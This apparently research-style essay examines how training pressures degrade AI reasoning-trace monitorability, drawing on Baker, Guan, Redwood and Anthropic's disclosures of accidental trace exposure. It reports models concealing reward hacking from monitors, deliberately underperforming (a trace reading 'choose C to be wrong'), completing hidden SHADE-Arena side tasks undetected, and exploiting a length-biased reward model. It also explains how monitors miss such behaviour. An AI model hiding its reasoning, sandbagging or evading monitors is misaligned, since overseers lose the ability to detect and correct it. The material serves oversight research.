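| Repairs the code, in English | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor's penalty removed the whole reward when a trace admitted to cheating, which gave the model an incentive to hide it. A pure language reward doesn't create this incentive, at least when a program computes the score by counting words, because admitting to cheating doesn't change the score.

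A language model that grades tidiness more broadly, by rewarding clear, professional reasoning, might well mark down "this is hard, let me fudge it", and the reward would then act much like the monitor's penalty. Filters on training examples can have the same effect. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a survey of published training recipes, reports that the developers of Qwen3 removed example traces that were incomprehensible or showed guesswork. Removing incomprehensible traces constrains form, but if the filter for guesswork misses guesses that don't look like guesses, the model learns from examples of unacknowledged guessing.

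Graders may also reward traits that developers didn't intend. According to the survey, the Chinese company MiniMax trained the traces of its M1 model heavily against a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model favored long responses, M1 learned to exploit this bias, and MiniMax had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind named these cases in the title of a 2026 paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. A penalty for admitting to cheating is in conflict with the reward for passing tests whenever cheating is the easiest way to pass. A language reward is close to orthogonal, because the model can solve most problems equally well in either language. Length penalties are orthogonal when the trace contains padding, but in conflict once the model has to cut steps it needs.

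### Experiments with length and monitors

Among constraints on form, length has the best recent evidence. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. One cut responses off at a fixed limit, another penalised departures from a target length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than others to the same question.

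To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its trace on the original one. The score is

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The untrained models scored between 29.8% and 38.4%. After training for brevity, the score was significantly lower in 11 of 15 settings, and in the worst cases it roughly halved.

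Most of the loss occurred because the trained models had become less consistent, so it is weaker support for the argument against form constraints than it seems. The models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no trace could have made them fully predictable. Across the 15 settings, changes in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in trace length. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, but the score went up.

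One of their examples does fit the worry about traces that look fine but mislead. Before training, an Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces reflected this. After training with a length target, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, although its answers no longer reliably followed it. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Training had rewarded only correct answers and the right length, not reasonable-sounding traces.

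Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability separately by adding something to the prompt that might sway the model, such as a user's political views or a remark that most colleagues favour a particular diagnosis. A monitor had to tell from the trace whether the addition had changed the answer. It mostly did as well with the shorter traces as with the originals, since acknowledging an influence may take only a sentence. It did worse only under very heavy compression, and the size of the drop depended on how much a model's traces had shrunk rather than on their final length.

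In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces and had another model grade the traces for completeness and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the average grade had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating in the version they selected for study.

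The distinction between neutral and conflicting rewards would predict this contrast between a mild loss and a near-total one. However, the comparison is not clean, because the models, tasks and measures all differ, and Anwar and colleagues chose the Qwen version for how often it concealed its failures. They also tested a reward that supports monitoring by favouring traces that carry more information about the output, and it restored much of what both kinds of training had lost.

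None of these experiments rewarded a model for writing in plain English. It would be easy to add this reward to Baker and colleagues' coding tasks and see whether GPT-4o still catches the cheating. The table above suggests little would change, but *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* lists it as an open question whether forcing models to reason in legible text drives some of the reasoning out of the trace.

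Developers have a good reason to be careful even with constraints on language. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitor can fail either because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't read it. A better monitor can sometimes read an illegible trace, but no monitor can recover information that isn't there. If a form constraint carries even a small risk of removing information, the developer is accepting that risk to solve a problem that a better monitor might have solved.

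### What the joint statements recommend

The July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues is more permissive than its reputation suggests. Its authors, about 40 people including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, ask developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. But the authors would accept direct training on reasoning steps if it greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability, and they warn that firmly committing to preserve traces as they are could rule out better safety methods.

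They also decline to say whether developers should show traces to the public. Users could spot and report problems, but developers would be under pressure to make the traces look safe.

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". It also deliberately does not recommend disclosing traces publicly, because doing so could pressure companies to sanitise what they publish. This position is convenient for companies that already hide their traces for commercial reasons, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

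The brief also treats illegibility as a harm. It suggests that a developer might reject a change to its algorithm that makes the model slightly more capable but the trace much harder to read. So developers should want readable traces but prefer not to train for them, and they can get them by choosing algorithms and data that happen to keep traces readable. These choices still select for readable text, but a developer makes them only a few times in a project, while a reward acts on every attempt in training.

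### The case for shaping the trace

Choosing algorithms may not be enough to keep traces legible. Traces can drift when only the answer earns a reward, as o3's vocabulary and Meta's trouble with gibberish show. Baker and colleagues accept that enough RL could produce a language that monitors don't understand. If so, a developer that leaves the language unconstrained to protect monitoring may end up with traces that its monitor can't read, and a better monitor would be little help if nobody knows what the words mean.

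Users also have a legitimate interest in reading the reasoning. OpenAI shows them a summary, but only a company that runs the model on its own servers can do this. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its raw trace, so its developer can't hide an ugly or embarrassing one. If the developer wants users to see readable reasoning, it has to train the model to write that way.

Harmful content is a more serious version of this problem. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user asking for help with a dangerous chemical. The model may write out information it shouldn't reveal before it decides to refuse, and if the user can see the trace, the refusal comes too late. A company that hosts its model can withhold or clean the trace, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this when others run it. This may be why DeepSeek included R1's trace in its harmlessness score. *Open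 Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* assumes that Qwen's developers did something similar, although they haven't said so. For these developers, training on the trace's content has a safety benefit, but it makes the trace less useful for monitoring.

The most ambitious objection to this restraint is that training on traces could make models better behaved. Rewarding only outcomes can reinforce right answers reached for bad reasons, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which supervising the reasoning steps reduced this problem. Some researchers also hope that a model trained to reason and act in the same character will have more stable values than one trained only to give acceptable answers.

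*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post, tentatively favours more training against monitors. It quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who warns against "an isolated demand for rigor". All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, but by convention developers accept this for outputs and object to it for traces. Nanda is defending research on training with a model's internals. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, because the answer depends on facts that nobody yet knows. The post extends this reasoning to monitors in general, so the question becomes which ones to train against. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts from much the same premise but concludes that training against detectors of bad outputs is also a mistake, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks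 good.

The convention has a practical benefit for traces, because a developer that grades only outputs can still use the trace to check whether the model is behaving well for good reasons. Once the developer also grades the trace, a clean trace is weaker evidence, because training has selected for clean traces. The post proposes dividing the available checks, training on some and keeping the rest for evaluation. That suits a developer with several strong and independent checks. A developer that relies mainly on the trace has no comparable check to hold back, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, methods for reading a model's internals can't yet replace the trace. A word-counting reward for plain English weakens this check only slightly, because it gives the model no information about what a monitor is looking for.

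## How does pressure reach the trace when nobody intends it?

A developer can decide not to reward traces for how they read and still shape them through training. Scoring code can pass the trace to a grader by mistake. Even when the grader receives only the answer, training on its scores changes the network that writes both the answer and the trace. The examples a model learns to imitate and the limits on trace length also shape the trace, and developers often choose these for reasons unrelated to how it reads.

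| Route | What the developer wants | Does hiding the trace from graders prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed trace | Better answers or actions | Yes |
| Spillover | Better answers | No |
| Inherited habits | A good starting point for RL | No |
| Safety examples | Reasoning that applies safety rules | No |
| Length pressure | Cheaper or faster responses | No |

### Exposed traces

During RL, software records each attempt as a prompt, a trace, any actions and an answer. If the grader is meant to judge only the outcome, the reward code has to remove the trace first. If it doesn't, a program that checks a number against a reference solution will usually ignore the trace, but a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, may give a lower score because the trace rambles, switches languages or mentions a shortcut. The mistake then constrains the trace's form and penalizes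 its content, with weights nobody chose.

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. Anthropic disclosed that an error had given reward code access to the trace in about 8% of the model's RL episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the graders with access to the trace included preference models. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

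Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already reported a smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Traces on such topics are more likely than most to contain something a grader would penalise, so these episodes may have had a disproportionate effect.

Anthropic's estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the trace and went into training changed again in August. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

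| Model | Earlier disclosure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% from one error, plus an unstated share from another | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Affected, no figure | Not in the quoted list |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | None | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview may have fallen because the new figure excludes exposed episodes that Anthropic did not train on. Mowshowitz treats all the August figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing nearly all of them were gone. According to a news summary from the brokerage Webull, new controls are meant to keep exposure below 0.1%.

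### Anthropic's policy before and after Claude 4.5

Before the Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic had no clear rule against training on traces. The system card for Opus 4.6 acknowledges that parts of the RL pipeline for earlier models could in principle have directly penalised some unwanted content in the trace. The April risk update says more firmly that some older models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

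Claude Opus 4 is one of these older models. Anthropic (2025) assessed the model's sabotage risk in a pilot report, which METR (2025) reviewed. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make traces harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts Opus 4 as a third case of exposed traces, but attributes it to unclear priorities at Anthropic rather than a bug.

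Anthropic says it has tried to avoid directly influencing traces during RL since the Claude 4.5 models. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the trace (Anthropic, 2025). Since Opus 4's traces had been exposed to training pressure only months before, "continued" probably refers to the earlier models in the 4.5 family.

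The policy is stricter about rewards than about training examples. Besides the error in the reward code, Anthropic lists a second exception for Mythos Preview. Some of the model's fine-tuning data came from older models' transcripts, and the filters that selected this data had access to the traces.

### Spillover from the answer

Spillover is a change in the trace caused by training aimed only at the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) showed that a model can learn to hide bad behaviour in its trace even when the training monitor checks only the output. The paper identified two mechanisms for this.

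One way that pressure on a model's answers can reach its trace is through the weights, since the same weights produce both. Suppose a model often tells the user "I hard-coded the expected result", and training penalises this. The update makes the phrase less likely in the answer by changing weights that also help to produce it in the trace, so it may become less likely there too. The model could learn to avoid the phrase only in answers, but the penalty doesn't favour that over avoiding it in both.

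The other mechanism is that the model writes its trace before its answer, so what it writes in the trace affects the answer. In a hypothetical example, a model hard-codes a test result in every attempt. Passing the test earns a reward of 1, and a grader that sees only the final message subtracts 1 if the message mentions the shortcut.

| Trace | Chance that the message mentions the shortcut | Average reward |
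|---|---|---|
| Mentions the shortcut | 80% | 0.2 |
| Does not mention it | 20% | 0.8 |

Training will make the silent traces more common, even though the grader never sees a trace and the model cheats equally often in both rows. Baker and colleagues created the same incentive by including a trace monitor in the reward. The incentive is weaker here because the penalty sometimes misses open traces and sometimes falls on silent ones.

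*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes a remedy for each mechanism. The developer can apply the output penalty only to the output tokens. In the example, both kinds of trace would then earn 1 for passing the test, so training would no longer favour silence. The developer can also use one set of weights for the trace and another for the answer, so that what training teaches about wording the answer doesn't carry over to the trace. In the paper's experiments, these remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

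Targeting the penalty and using separate weights for the trace and the answer each address only one of the two mechanisms. If the developer targets the penalty but keeps one set of weights, learning to leave something out of the answer can still affect the trace. If the developer uses two sets of weights but doesn't target the penalty, the weights that write the trace still get more reward when the trace leaves it out. Using two sets of weights also makes a large model more expensive to train and run.

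Developers also train answers to be clear, polite and well laid out, and some of this style could carry over to the trace even without a constraint on its form. If a model's traces are very readable, the training of its answers may be part of the reason, which makes it harder to tell whether traces drift by default.

Some evidence suggests that this carry-over is limited, and that a model can write its traces and its answers in quite different styles. OpenAI found that models readily follow instructions about the form of their answers but break similar instructions about their traces. The traces of o3 were full of the words "overshadow" and "vantage", but its answers to users were not.

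Claude models may separate less sharply their private reasoning and the response users see. Anthropic reports in its 2026 documents on both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that these models sometimes write text resembling their private reasoning in that response. Graders judge the response, so any preference for user-friendly writing puts direct pressure on text that closely resembles a trace. Anthropic suggests that this may make Mythos Preview less likely to mention secrets in its reasoning.

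### Habits inherited from older models

A cold start, in which a model first learns to reason by imitating an older model's traces, passes on whatever the older model had learned to write or leave out. Opus 4.6 started this way from the traces of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview also started from older traces. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of on Mythos Preview's traces, because the older traces ultimately derive from models that had some incentive to avoid harmful content in their reasoning.

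Pressure on an older model's traces can affect a new model even if nobody grades traces in the new model's own training. If the older model has learned to solve a problem without mentioning a shortcut, a new model that imitates its trace can learn to do the same. Redwood Research thinks the effect may extend well beyond the tasks in those examples, because imitating traces that clearly leave out some of the older model's reasoning may teach the new model to omit reasoning in general.

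Filters can strengthen the effect. Suppose 5% of an older model's traces mention a shortcut, and a filter removes 90% of these and nothing else. Of every 1,000 traces, 955 remain, and 5 of them, or about 0.5%, mention a shortcut. If the next model mentions shortcuts at that rate and the developer filters its traces in the same way, about 0.05% of the traces used to train the model after it will mention one.

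Filtering out traces that mention shortcuts may be what the developer wants if models mention shortcuts only when they take them, because the filter then also removes examples of cheating. But it keeps traces in which the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough about its filters to show how strongly they selected against mentions of shortcuts, or whether they removed honest admissions along with bad behaviour.

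Inheritance also makes a mistake harder to undo. Fixing the reward code protects later RL runs, but traces from an affected model may already be among the training examples for its successor. A developer could start again from traces that predate the fault, but would lose whatever better reasoning the newer model had learned. The older pipeline may also have had problems, as Anthropic's did.

### Safety training and o3's repeated words

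Some safety training deliberately targets the trace's content rather than its form. In deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3, a model learns to recall written safety rules in its trace and apply them before answering. The model first learns to do this by imitating example traces. These examples can shape the trace even if the developer keeps it out of the reward during RL.

One researcher had thought that o3's strange wording came entirely from RL on capabilities, then gained access to versions of the model from before its safety training. Traces from those versions lacked the released model's extreme repetition, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". The repeated filler words therefore became much more common later, before release.

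That doesn't prove safety training caused the increase, because the comparison is between different points in one model's development, and anything else that changed in between could be responsible. OpenAI hasn't published a version that received the same amount of further training without the safety material. The researcher also cautioned that the result doesn't show that imitating example traces necessarily harms legibility.

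It is also unclear why imitation would have this effect. If the examples were in ordinary prose, copying them should have reduced the repetition. Perhaps a model that already used the odd words wrote the examples, or the repetition grew during a later round of RL. Safety training can't explain all of o3's odd vocabulary, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the use of words like "watchers" was already changing before that training began.

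OpenAI could test this with three copies of the model from just before safety training. One would get the original safety examples, another the same examples paraphrased into plain English, and the third an equal amount of unrelated training. If only the copy with the original examples began to repeat filler words, the wording of the examples would be the cause. If both safety-trained copies did, the cause would more likely be something else about safety training.

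### Shorthand from length pressure

Developers usually penalise length to save time and computing power, but the penalty also favours the clipped phrasing described earlier.

Even a tiny length penalty can push strongly toward clipped traces. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are right, and the reward is 1 − γ × length in tokens. Eight traces are in plain English and take 1,000 tokens, and the other eight give the same reasoning in clipped phrases and take 900. With γ at 0.00001, the rewards are 0.990 and 0.991. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so DeepSeek-R1's formula gives each clipped trace an advantage of +1 and each plain one −1. γ cancels out, as λ did for the language reward.

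This pressure is also strongest on questions the model has already mastered, but the model may learn a general habit from them and apply it to harder ones.

Length pressure can also remove remarks that don't help with the answer, such as a doubt, a reason for choosing one method over another, or an admission that the model is guessing. The outcome reward doesn't favor keeping them, and each one adds tokens. Still, Anwar et al. and Lewis-Lim et al. found mostly modest losses in monitorability after training for brevity.

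### Did Anthropic's errors change the traces?

The errors didn't make Claude's traces visibly strange. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes them as consistently understandable and written in the same ordinary language as its answers. To test for information hidden in the wording, Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 9,000 mathematics traces from a version of Mythos Preview late in training, and another copy on the same traces paraphrased by a different model. Both copies performed about equally well on mathematics, so the exact wording probably carried little information useful to the model.

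That test covers only mathematics, and it can't show what a trace leaves out. SHADE-Arena, a set of tests, gives better evidence on omissions. Its prompts tell a model to complete a main task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic later ran the tests with a stronger monitor, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest when it reasoned at length, because its trace stayed on the main task. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught it. Opus 4.6's earlier 26% figure therefore depends heavily on how much reasoning the test allowed.

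In April, Anthropic was unsure whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thought some effect on secret-keeping was plausible. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the exposure had made the model's traces substantially harder to monitor, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but saw no evidence that they had become less faithful.

Mythos Preview had the highest known exposure and was the best at keeping the side task out of its trace, which fits that belief. But it was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has no copy trained without the error to compare it with.

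Because the April error affected only some types of task, it offers a partial substitute for that comparison. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Mythos Preview might control its traces differently on programming, which the error didn't affect, than on office work or computer use, which it did. Anthropic could measure how the gap between these task types changed from Opus 4.5, the last model before the known errors, to Mythos Preview. If silence increased mainly on office work and computer use, the error would be the likely cause. If it increased equally across all the task types, spillover or greater capability would be more plausible, although a habit learned on office work could also spread to programming.

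### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research objects more to the process that allowed these errors than to the harm they caused. It thinks that after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its procedures enough to prevent another. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for checking that all of them kept the trace away from graders. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check for later models in a couple of weeks.

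Redwood worries that the same carelessness could spoil other safety tests. Developers keep certain tests out of training so that the results stay valid, and they will depend more on these tests as models become more dangerous and do more of the development work. Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on traces being monitorable, so these errors may not represent how carefully Anthropic handles the measures it does rely on. It also acknowledges that outsiders can criticise the errors only because Anthropic disclosed them.

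Anthropic says that preference models saw some of the traces. Even a grader instructed to judge only completion might give a lower score to an attempt whose trace included a plan to fake the result. Some readers doubted that this exposure mattered, arguing that the reward for an office or computer task should depend only on whether the model finished the job. That may be true when a simple program assigns the reward.

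Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Claude's traces reveal considerably less of its reasoning than the traces of OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the trace. He puts more weight on spillover than on the accidental exposures, which he doesn't think are the main cause, because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output. He also considers inherited habits a plausible cause. He expects all this mostly to make a model less inclined to write down reasoning it could do internally, rather than better at doing hard reasoning without writing it down.

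The episode counts give some support to this guess. Exposure affected 2.7% of the episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas spillover could act in any episode where a grader judges the output. If the pressure simply added up across episodes, spillover in the other 97.3% would match exposure even if it were only about 3% as strong per episode. But nobody has measured its strength, and a few episodes on sensitive topics late in training could have an outsized effect.

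The contrast with OpenAI is harder to interpret. Graders also judge the answers of OpenAI's models, so spillover alone doesn't explain why those models would describe their intentions more openly. Claude would also have to separate its trace from its answer less sharply than they do, or have inherited more reticence from older models. Both are plausible, but outsiders can't test either without access to the training runs. Fixing the reward code looks necessary but probably not sufficient to restore whatever openness Claude's traces have lost.

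### Two checks for exposed traces

Redwood proposes inspecting a random sample of the exact inputs that graders receive. If a share p of episodes expose the trace, the chance that n random samples include none of them is

(1 − p)^n

If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. If 0.01% are affected, that chance is about 99%. The table also gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one exposed trace.

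| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 6% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

So an hour or two spent reading 100 samples would almost certainly have revealed the largest error, but only if the reader knew that a trace shouldn't be there. Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this may have contributed to the problem. Checking Anthropic's reported target of under 0.1% would take thousands of samples, so a program would have to do most of the searching.

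Purely random sampling is also inefficient, because these faults tend to cluster. The smallest error affected only one kind of request, so a developer that inspected a few inputs from every type of task would probably have caught it without looking at 30,000 episodes. Redwood also suggests taking extra samples from the most influential parts of training, such as the end. Before a model's first full training run, though, the developer may not have a representative set of tasks to sample from.

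Redwood's other check is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes. A developer can run it automatically:

1. Take a finished attempt and keep the prompt, actions and answer exactly as they are.
2. Replace the trace, or insert a sentence such as "I can't solve this, so I'll make up a result".
3. Send both versions through the same reward code.
4. Repeat this for many attempts and compare the average rewards.

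A reward that depends only on the answer should stay the same when a sentence is inserted into the trace. When the grader is a language model, its scores may vary for identical inputs, so the developer first has to measure that variation. Suppose repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 100 pairs of attempts with and without the sentence, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2 × √2 / √100, or about 0.03. If the sentence lowers the average reward by 0.1, the trace is almost certainly reaching the grader.

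The edit has to be one that would change the score if the grader had access to the trace. Replacing one bland trace with another might not, so developers should try several kinds of edit, including gibberish, a switch of language and an admission of cheating. The results would also show what kind of pressure the fault had created. If gibberish lowers the reward but an admission doesn't, the grader has mainly been constraining form.

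Before adding any new training task to a run, a developer can inspect the grader's inputs for traces, including ones the grader ignores, and edit traces to test whether they affect the reward. Neither check can detect spillover, because the reward code may be working correctly and the grader may receive only the answer. To detect it, the developer has to compare traces from before and after training on outputs, ideally alongside a second run that applies the output penalty only to output tokens.

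## How do messy traces affect a monitor?

A monitor checks a trace for particular things, such as a plan to fake a test result. Researchers have to measure how readable a trace is separately from how much a monitor can detect in it, because a monitor can often find these things in messy text and can miss them in text that anyone could read.

### Measures of legibility

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
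|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Whether people can follow the trace | Gaps that readers fill in without noticing |
| Ratings by a model | A language model's grade for clarity | Passages that a strong grader can follow but a weaker monitor can't |
| Counts of foreign or rare words | How far the vocabulary departs from ordinary text | Ordinary words that have changed their meaning |
| Weak-to-strong legibility | How well a weaker model answers when it sees part of the trace | Reasoning about anything except the answer |

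Human ratings come closest to what a user experiences, but they take a long time to collect. One model that Roytburg and colleagues studied writes an average of 5,716 tokens per trace, or roughly 4,300 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 17 minutes to read one trace and nearly 300 hours to read a thousand.

Grading by a model removes most of that cost, which is why both Emmons and colleagues and Jose used it. But the grader is usually a stronger model than the small, cheap monitor developers often want to use. Counting words is cheaper still and gives the same result every time, so it suits a developer comparing hundreds of saved versions of a model, but it can't distinguish a sensible Chinese technical term from a stray one.

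A trace that uses "scoreboard" to mean a grader could do well on all four measures, so catching semantic drift still requires people to label what the words refer to.

### What a weaker model gains from a stronger model's trace

Roytburg and colleagues measured weak-to-strong legibility on 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA) and the logic puzzles in the American law school admission test. They split each trace into sentences, gave a weaker model longer and longer openings, and each time let it write up to 1,024 tokens to finish the problem. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had been trained to write reasoning traces.

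The main score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the openings. Here is an invented example with four openings for each of two traces.

| Share of the trace shown | Accuracy with trace A | Accuracy with trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 70% | 10% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 30% |

Both traces reach the same conclusion, but trace A helps the weaker model throughout, while trace B helps little until the end. A second score measures how evenly the help is spread, so a trace can't do well on both scores just by stating the answer in its first line.

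The table below shows results for seven of the 12 models. Rank 1 means the most helpful traces in the third column and the shortest in the fourth.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
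| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The three models with the longest traces took the top three places in the ranking. The traces of Kimi and R1 are also repetitive and often change direction, which most people would call messy. The ranking stayed broadly similar (a correlation of 0.73) after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length alone doesn't explain it. The order was also much the same when they left out every opening that contained the answer, so the ranking doesn't come mainly from traces that give away the answer early.

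They conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for helpfulness, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. This seems too strong to me as a general claim about capable models. Kimi and R1 are among the four most accurate models, yet they ranked first and third for helpfulness. The published ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is easily compatible with no relationship in such a small group.

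The study is also limited as evidence about monitors, because it covers only problems that all 12 models solved, and finishing someone else's mathematics is a different task from noticing that a model has cheated. Roytburg and colleagues found that, in mathematics and logic, traces that help weaker models more are also easier for weak monitors to check. The link was weaker when the reasoning relied on facts, presumably because a small model can redo a calculation but can't verify a chemical property it never learned.

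DeepSeek and Mistral both used language rewards, yet R1 came third and Magistral-Small came last. Keeping to one language evidently doesn't determine how much a weaker reader gets from a trace. The number of steps the model writes down seems to matter much more.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's tests measure whether a monitor can extract the right information from a trace, rather than how readable the trace is. Garbled text therefore lowers a model's score only if it hides something the monitor needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) divides the suite's 13 evaluations, which span 24 environments, into three types, each with its own way of establishing the right answer.

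- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one, the prompt warns the model that OpenAI won't deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then does worse, the monitor should find evidence that the warning was the reason.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution. If a mathematics problem requires one of two theorems and the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to tell which theorem it used.
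- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result itself reveals something. If nobody can honestly make a set of programming tests pass and the model makes them pass, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find the decision to do so.

Intervention tests are the hardest to run well, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Guan and colleagues always tell the monitor that the prompt contained the change, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to rely on the model's output. When they released part of the suite in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they added a filter to make the estimates more robust on questions where chance variation is much larger than the effect of the change.

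The score is the product of two rates:

score = (share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it leaves alone)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The monitor flags 80 of these and also flags 45 of the 900 honest attempts. It catches 80% of the cheating and passes 95% of the honest work, so its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0.

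This score doesn't depend on how often the model cheats. If another model cheats in only 10 of 1,000 attempts, the same monitor will flag about 8 of these along with roughly 50 honest attempts. The share of flags that are correct falls from 64% to 14%, although the monitor is just as good at telling the two apart. The score stays at 0.76, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

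That also makes the score a poor guide to the workload in real use. A monitor that gets 99% of each kind of case right scores 0.98, but if 1 attempt in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

### What made traces easier to monitor in 2025

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 as the monitor for most of their tests. It did much better with only the trace than with only the model's actions and final answer, and it generally did best with all three.

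Most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. This second result comes partly from asking the same models to reason for longer, so it isn't just a difference between verbose and terse models. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its trace is considerably easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing power, and the system is sometimes slightly less capable.

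Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, even when it was much weaker than the model it was monitoring. The gains were steeper when it could see the trace. This is encouraging for messy traces, since a monitor can work out more of the text when it reasons for longer.

Guan and colleagues found that further RL didn't materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale OpenAI had then reached, which was reassuring. Their tests did detect the damage when they deliberately added rewards that acted on the trace, so the tests could pick up at least some kinds of deterioration.

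### Useful mess and misleading order

One of the clearest traces that Guan and colleagues show is unpolished. In the cybersecurity test, the model decides to fail and writes, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Those words are enough for the monitor to recognize the decision.

Messy traces are harder to monitor when the mess affects the words a monitor needs as evidence. In a process test, one model solved a problem with the Chinese remainder theorem, but its text was confusing and never named the theorem. Guan and colleagues class that trace as unmonitorable. A trace that wandered for pages and then named the theorem once would have been monitorable.

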